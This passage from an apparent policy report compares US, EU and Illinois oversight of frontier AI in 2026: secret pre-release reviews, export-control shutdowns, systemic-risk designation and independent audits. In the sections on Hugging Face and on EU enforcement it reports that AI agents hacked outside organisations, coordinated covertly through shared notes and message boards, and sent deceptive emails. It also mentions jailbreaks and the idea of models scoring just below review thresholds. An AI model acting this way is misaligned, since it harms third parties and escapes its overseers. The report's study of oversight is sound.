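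An auditor could compare the access logs with a list of authorised people, but no published account mentions an inspector from outside the government and the developers. It is also unclear whose employees the limits apply to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took them to apply to the developer's own staff. If so, a company would have to restrict its internal use of a new model during the review, which neither California nor New York requires.

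Asking for models that are nearly ready makes the test results more relevant, because further training could change what an early version can do. But it leaves little time to fix any problems the government finds, and the developer may already have used the model internally for months.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). There is also no official list of participants. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

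### The case for secrecy and the objections

Officials have given few reasons for keeping the framework private. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If developers knew the tasks, a model could learn the answers in training and appear more capable than it was. A developer that wanted to avoid review could instead train its model to score just below the threshold. The tasks might also show foreign hackers which weaknesses the NSA considers most serious.

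None of this explains why the government should conceal who conducts the review, how long it can last or how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review models with advanced hacking abilities before release. She points out that officials have for decades published export-control thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping their assessment methods classified. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review without publishing its test questions. She also wants a fixed maximum review period, after which a developer could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power.

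Companies outside the meetings can't tell whether the framework will apply to them. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from left and right wanted the document published. Smaller laboratories told Nolan that customers might prefer "government-approved" closed models. A large developer could advertise that its model had completed the review, while a small competitor might not know how to apply.

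Early access also has commercial value. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August, with no published criteria for joining them. A bank on the list can use a new model to look for flaws in its systems weeks before a competitor that is not. Allied governments do not know whether they qualify either, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, raises the hypothetical case of a president secretly giving one political party early access before an election and denying it to the other. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because the criteria are unpublished.

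Other critics object to the choice of an intelligence agency. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, told Nolan that the work belongs in an agency where people can see and question it. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian agency that had been testing models, to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources quoted by the *Wall Street Journal* and summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

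### Leaving out open models

The reported framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. One practical reason is that many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have little incentive to cooperate with the NSA. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese model families, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He expects the government to deal with them through limits on access and procurement.

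The exclusion matters because open models are only months behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. On hacking ability, which matters most for this order, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months.

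At that rate, by about December 2026 or January 2027, open models would match the hacking ability of a closed model released in June 2026. The review can therefore give defenders a useful head start of some months to repair their systems, but it doesn't prevent the same ability from becoming freely available soon afterwards. Review before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A developer can still withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June.

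A rule that covered only "state-of-the-art" models would probably miss most open models even without the exclusion, because they are less capable than the leading models. A fixed threshold of hacking ability would eventually cover them. If a level of ability justified a review in June, it is hard to see why an open model with the same ability should not need one in December, when anyone can download it and run it without supervision.

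The strongest reason for the exclusion is competition. If American open models faced delays that Chinese ones did not, users might switch to the Chinese models, and the government would learn less about what people were running. But the exclusion may not help American developers much. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The government could at least offer a voluntary review for the few most capable American open models. Under the order's limit, this would add at most a month before partner release, and it would not affect smaller developers. According to Nolan, some companies that work with open weights do not know whether they would be allowed to submit a model.

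### The Anthropic shutdown and the GPT-5.6 preview

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two models by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off access for all its customers to make sure it complied.

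The department used export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, and gave the company no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The company called the order a misunderstanding. It told the press that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", LBC reported.

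Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). The shutdown lasted nineteen days. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic on stronger security before the models returned.

During the shutdown, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June it launched the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the general release followed on 9 July. Later that month Google said it had also given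 the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it.

### Licensing in practice

Under a licensing regime, an authority normally sets conditions, companies need approval before acting, and acting without approval has consequences. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created an equivalent without a law, through steps that amount to licensing only when combined. It says officials decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, and that the Anthropic shutdown serves as an implicit threat to any company that resists.

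Critics of regulation reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the scheme looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Biden's reporting rules did not involve officials in release dates.

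In the best reply, a contributor to Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without a statute, that the order invokes none, and that courts would immediately block an attempt. Export controls rest on separate powers that predate the order. The Commerce Department also acted in June, before Anthropic had any framework to refuse, so the shutdown can't have been a punishment for skipping the review. On this account, a company remains free to decline, and OpenAI merely agreed to a request. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

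This reply correctly describes the law but underestimates the pressure on developers. Anthropic lost its two newest models for nineteen days, and a court case about the directive could easily have taken longer. A developer that expects hundreds of millions of dollars from a launch would reasonably accept a two-week delay to avoid the same treatment, even if it were unsure that officials would retaliate. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its designation as a "supply chain risk", which gives other companies some reason to worry that officials might use such powers selectively.

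"Licensing" is still too strong a word for the whole scheme. The public record shows one forced withdrawal, one delayed release and several companies giving the government early access, perhaps for their own reasons, but no case of officials refusing to approve a model under the framework. Open models need no approval, and many companies with less advanced systems will probably not take part, according to Axios's sources. But for the few companies that build the leading closed models, taking part is voluntary mainly in the legal sense. This would be tested more clearly if one of them released a new model without review.

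A real licensing law might protect developers better in some respects, because it could give them a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal, none of which the order provides. De Mooy asks for all three, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to add judicial review of any order that restricts a model.

### What the review missed at Hugging Face

In July, while officials were still writing the framework, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an attack that involved an unreleased model. At a security conference in August, two OpenAI researchers traced the attack's origins to early May, according to an account that Nolan summarises. Agents struggling with their assigned hacking tasks had started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partly working attacks and divided up the work.

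A review that starts up to 30 days before a model reaches trusted partners would probably have come too late, because the model caused harm while OpenAI was still testing it and companies were told to submit models that were close to release. Only oversight during development could have caught the agents' notes in May or June. *The New York Times* reported from company emails that some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security months before the attack, and that executives had pushed for faster testing without adequate checks (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). An auditor with access to those emails could have reported the problem without testing the model.

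Axios's unnamed sources said the final framework contains no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, but did not rule out a confidential channel to the government. A White House official said only that the government was still working with industry to carry out the framework. The omission matters because OpenAI's case was not unique. Anthropic confirmed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems three times, and Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Meta's model had gained internet access during a test because Irregular, an outside testing company, had misconfigured it. A reporting rule that applied only to developers might therefore miss some incidents caused by outside testers.

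A cyber benchmark also measures what a model can do, not whether it will attack without being asked. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nolan. These included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the results don't show how they behave in ordinary use. US officials had dealt closely with the developers of both models before allowing or accepting their wide release, but the public can't tell whether the officials had tested for this kind of behaviour.

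### Auditors by 31 December

The attack on Hugging Face helped bring about a second voluntary scheme, which does include audits. On 29 September Trump issued a further executive order on "super intelligence" and announced an agreement with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, promising internal controls to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

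The agreement originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic must each form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee.

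This sequence is awkward because the auditors could start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist. Appointing them early might help if they can point out vague or untestable standards while the company is still writing them. But an auditor that helps to write the standards is less independent when it later judges compliance with them. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

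The agreement covers only the companies that signed it and doesn't use any test of their models to decide who is covered. Microsoft attended the August meeting on the framework but is not among the six signatories. Neither is Amazon, which developed the leading American open model. The signatories' promise to hire an auditor is at least specific and public, so anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether they kept it, but the agreement provides no penalty if they did not.

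## The European Union: designation of models with systemic risk

Unlike California and New York, the European Union requires a developer to notify the regulator, with evidence, when a model crosses the compute threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, the regulator is the European Commission, the EU's executive body, acting through its AI Office. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no revenue threshold, so a laboratory with billions in investment and no sales has the same duties as Google.

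The Act has two tiers of duties. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name (a "provider") must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include hacking, harmful manipulation, damage to fundamental rights and models that escape human control, as well as biological, chemical or nuclear disasters.

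### From training plan to public list

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission does not have to test a large model before the duties for systemic-risk models apply.

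The European Commission (2024) said it intended the threshold to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model at this level cost tens of millions of euros. According to a May 2026 count by CSIS, the threshold covers about six times as many models as the American one.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers usually plan the compute for a large training run in advance, so the deadline can fall before training has finished. For example, a company that committed on 1 March to a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if the run lasted until summer. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

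The provider may argue in the same notification that its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it has to support this with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". These arguments should rest on the model's capabilities, according to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). A company might have a good case if its expensive training run produced a model far less capable than the best. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its status. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

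The Commission can also designate a model itself, including one below 10^25 FLOP or one whose provider failed to notify, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced this panel of 60 independent experts in June. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must include the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the reasons for concern, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can also seek information about a model if a third of its members approve.

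Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for these designations:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
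- the number of registered end users

The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a score that triggers designation. The Commission could designate a fairly small model because it was very good at hacking, or because so many businesses depended on it that a fault would spread widely. This partly addresses Governor Newsom's complaint that a compute threshold ignores small, dangerous models, although the Act's model rules still cover only general-purpose ones. The drawback is that a company whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate it.

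A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must contain objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Article 52 allows these requests only for models that the Commission designated itself. It has no equivalent procedure for a model that crossed the compute threshold and then fell behind the frontier, even though the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

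The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A customer or rival could see from this list that a particular model was missing, which won't be possible with New York's list because it will name only companies.

### What the 2026 amendments left alone

The Act, as amended up to 27 July 2026, still contains the 10^25 threshold. The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes this necessary. It can do so through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the Commission writes but that the European Parliament and the national governments can block.

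A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act, but not the rules for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) had set out. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

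### Which models are general-purpose, and who provides a modified one

Systemic-risk status applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines loosely as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines with a more specific criterion. A model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. By the usual approximation, a model with 10^9 parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 1.7 × 10^13 training tokens. The criterion is only indicative. A weather model trained with far more compute would not meet it, because it doesn't generate language or turn text into images or video.

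Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that firms making only a small modification should not be "unduly burdened". Most fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original's compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that even above the threshold, the company's duties as a provider are limited to the modification.

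Orrick also notes that the one-third test does not apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer therefore can't divide its work into several "new" models, each below the threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge, smaller or more efficient variants also count as general-purpose if the larger model they came from did. This rule covers some of the small derived models that the Californian and New York definitions miss, but only for the lower tier of duties.

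When two companies train a model in turn, it can cross the threshold without either clearly having to notify the Commission. Suppose one releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the first company stayed below it, and the second added only 22% of the original compute, too little to make it a provider under the one-third test. California's law has a similar gap, but the Commission can close this one by designating the model under Annex XIII if it learns of the model.

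### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models in general terms. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives the details in its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that doesn't sign can show compliance in another way. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, later drew on the chapter for its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025).

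Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires signatories, as well as testing each model for systemic risk themselves, to have qualified, independent external evaluators test it. Evaluators must know the relevant field of risk, have experience testing models, have proper information security, and agree to keep commercial secrets.

Access matters as much as expertise, because developers have often given outside testers little more than customers get. Under the Code, evaluators should receive enough access, information, time and other resources for the job. In its summary of the rules, the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives examples of what access may include:

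- the model's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes as it works
- gradients, which show how small changes would affect its output
- logits, the raw scores from which it picks the next token
- its written chain of thought
- the version with the fewest safeguards

Testing a version of the model without safeguards can change the result completely. A tester who asks the public version for help with a pathogen may learn only that it refuses, while the version without safeguards shows what a user could get from the model after bypassing its refusals. The Code also forbids the developer to store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train the model on the test questions.

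A signatory can skip external evaluation in two cases. In the first, the model is "similarly safe" to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the Code's process. The signatory judges this from benchmark scores and what it knows about both models' design and abilities. In the second, the signatory has looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint one. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

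The Code's first draft had no such detailed exemptions. It asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and suitable third parties, The Decoder reported.

### Why an external evaluation is not a compliance audit

An external evaluator under Appendix 3.5 tests a model but is not asked whether the developer has complied with the Act, the Code or its own safety framework. For example, if a developer hires biologists who try for four weeks to get dangerous instructions out of a new model and fail, their report won't cover whether the weights are secure or whether staff reported last month's incident on time.

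The developer relies mainly on internal checks to verify its compliance. At least once a year, it reviews whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. Under Commitment 8 of the Code, it also divides responsibility for systemic risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The person in charge of assurance tells the board, or a similar body, whether the company's risk procedures work. That person can call on outside assurance where appropriate, but the Code doesn't require a yearly opinion from an independent auditor.

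The Commission's own evaluations under Article 92 of the Act come closer to an audit because they can test compliance, but they are still investigations that the Commission starts when it sees a need.

| | External evaluation under the Code | Commission evaluation under Article 92 | Independent compliance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor | The developer | The Commission | Usually the developer |
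| Subject | A model's systemic risks | A provider's compliance or a model's systemic risks | The developer's conduct, against stated criteria |
| Timing | As part of the risk assessment, unless exempt | When the Commission lacks information or suspects a risk | At fixed intervals, usually every year |
| Result | Findings that the developer reports to the AI Office | Evidence for orders or fines | A signed conclusion |

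The EU could also have required independent audits. Its Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to pay for one every year.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes each of these powers.

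The European Commission may evaluate a model under Article 92 when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through a programming interface or other means, including access to source code. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must grant access and how the Commission chooses the experts. It also gives a provider facing a fine the right to see the file and answer the preliminary findings in writing. The American review under Executive Order 14409 has no comparable published procedure.

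Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to fulfil a neglected duty, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It usually begins with a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers or for refusing access to a model, which gives it some protection against a dishonest calculation of training compute.

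The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build products on a model report its provider. Either channel could reveal a model that nobody had notified the Office about.

The staff for this work is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people just before the enforcement powers took effect. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put it at 38. A single laboratory may have more people than that working on safety.

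### The first requests and two pending investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Recipients with systemic-risk models also received questions about their additional duties. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly ones not yet in informal contact with the office.

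By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said it had received an incident report about this but did not say when. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and said the EU could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

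OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three organisations during tests, first handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control the same month.

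In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to Bloomberg's sources, formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, it had therefore used the mildest of them against OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened proceedings that could end in a fine.

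### Does the Act cover tests inside a laboratory?

The incidents may fall outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so several lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

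Stanciuc reports that the Commission would probably answer that such an incident could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The notification procedure gives this some support, because a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, so at least one duty can begin before release. The exemption also ends when a model reaches the market, so a company that was testing a released model could not rely on the exemption. But for a wholly unreleased model, the lawyers' reading of the text is more straightforward. If they are right, the Act's strongest powers do not cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents did their damage, and neither did the American review.

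### Objections from industry and from critics of the exemptions

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, PPC Land reported. The company argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta has a point about external evaluation, which the Code made the normal case. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models and try to make them misbehave, but one of the recitals that explain its articles allows this testing to be internal or external. However, Meta can prove its compliance without signing the Code, and the Commission can request information from providers whether or not they sign. External testing is also the most obvious way to correct for a developer's interest in a reassuring result.

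The Act exempts open-source models from some requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk. Companies that release open models might object that they can't control what users do with the weights. Even so, the Act's approach seems sounder than excluding open models entirely, as the reported American framework does, because nobody can recall an open model after release.

Other critics find the exemptions from external evaluation too wide. The "similarly safe" exemption is sensible for a minor update, because repeating a month of tests on a nearly identical model would waste scarce experts' time. But the developer makes the comparison, partly from benchmark scores, and two models with equal scores may behave very differently when they work unsupervised for days. The other exemption, for developers that cannot find evaluators, rewards those that offer terms too poor for anyone to accept. The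 AI Office could limit both problems by asking for the comparison or evidence of the failed call for evaluators before release, and by using its own experts under Article 92 when the developer's reasons look weak.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made the broader criticism that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and evaluation results for itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that access alone would not be enough, because developers also choose what counts as "safe", which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification that would make developers disclose these choices without dictating them. Hungary has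 suggested going further and placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, but a unit of fewer than 40 people could hardly staff them.

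## Illinois: the first law to require yearly independent audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require a yearly audit of each large developer by an outside body, which the EU's code of practice does not require. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July. The bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (Governing, 2026).

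Most of the act follows the California and New York laws, including their compute and revenue thresholds and the ten topics of a frontier AI framework. The audit clause, Section 10(d), is new.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), large developers must register with the state from 1 January 2027, but their framework and audit duties begin a year later. Some summaries, including one by the law firm Cooley, say the whole law takes effect on 1 January 2028.

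### The audit clause, step by step

A developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later. A company that first earns more than $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin on 1 April. The clause sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a developer could apparently hire one in December 2028 and receive the first report well into 2029.

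The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore use outside AI researchers for the technical work, as long as it has hired such people before. No public body certifies auditors. The developer decides whether its auditor is competent, and the attorney general would probably have to go to court to challenge that decision.

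The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. This excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it doesn't clearly exclude one that also sells the developer consulting services. The developer chooses the auditor and may choose a different one after a critical report. The law firm Akerman estimates that the audit requirement will apply to perhaps a dozen companies. A specialist firm that audits four of them would lose a quarter of its income from these audits if one left, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

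The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. But the developer may restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove documents, and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. These limits make sense for files that could help a thief steal a model's weights, but auditors normally keep a record of their evidence so that someone else can check their conclusion later. If every test log has to stay in the developer's building, nobody can check the auditor's work without the developer's help.

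The clause also gives the auditor no express right to interview employees or test a model. An auditor could ask for both in its contract. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to settle the security rules in that contract well in advance.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
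- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to carry out its duties and given them enough authority
- a list of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have
- the audit's method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
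- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

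### What "substantially complied" covers

The act doesn't define "substantially complied", so the auditor has to decide how much each failure matters, and two competent auditors could disagree about the same records. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running 40 tests before release and runs 39. If the missing test was the only one for biological weapons, few experts would call that substantial compliance. Because the report must also describe material deviations, readers may at least learn about the missing test, whatever the auditor concludes overall.

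The audit covers "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which deals with the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on false statements. An auditor would check whether a developer followed its own procedure for handling incidents, because the framework must describe one. The auditor would not have to check whether the developer reported critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15. Several law firms describe the audit more broadly, as covering the whole act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor checks compliance with "the Act's obligations".

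The ban on false statements gives the auditor something to examine besides the developer's own rules. If a company announces that its new model offers no meaningful help with weapons, the auditor can compare that claim with the internal test results. As in California, though, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

### A weak framework, followed perfectly

The developer writes most of the criteria for its own audit. Its framework must describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, but the act sets no minimum standard for any of them. Consider an imaginary company with the following framework:

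| Topic | What the framework promises | What the company did | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | A model is dangerous if it can plan and carry out a biological attack with no human help | Applied this definition to the test results | Followed |
| Tests | Two employees test each new model for one day | Two employees tested the model for one day | Followed |
| Safeguards | The chief executive considers extra safeguards for a dangerous model | Added none, because the model did not meet the definition | Followed |
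| Outside assessors | The company uses them where it sees a need | Recorded that it saw no need | Followed |

Even if the model could guide a biology student through every step of making a pathogen, it wouldn't meet the company's definition, because the student would have to do the laboratory work. The auditor would find that the company had kept all four promises and could report substantial compliance. A strict auditor might object that the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with weapons, so the company's threshold misses a risk it should identify. But the act refers to thresholds "used by" the developer and sets no standard for how strict they must be.

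A more careful competitor could receive a worse report. If it promised six weeks of testing by an outside laboratory but released its model after five, the auditor might report a material deviation, and the attorney general could sue the company for breaking its framework. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts this, since customers and journalists can compare the two and any later changes to them.

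Scott Wisor is policy director of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill. He described the same problem in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). A developer could do everything in its framework and have an evaluator confirm it, he said, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants outside evaluators to judge the risks themselves and whether a model is ready for release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the modest audit for now because experts still disagree about how to measure safety. But it wants other states to set standards for what counts as an adequate framework.

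### The state sees only the redacted report

A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

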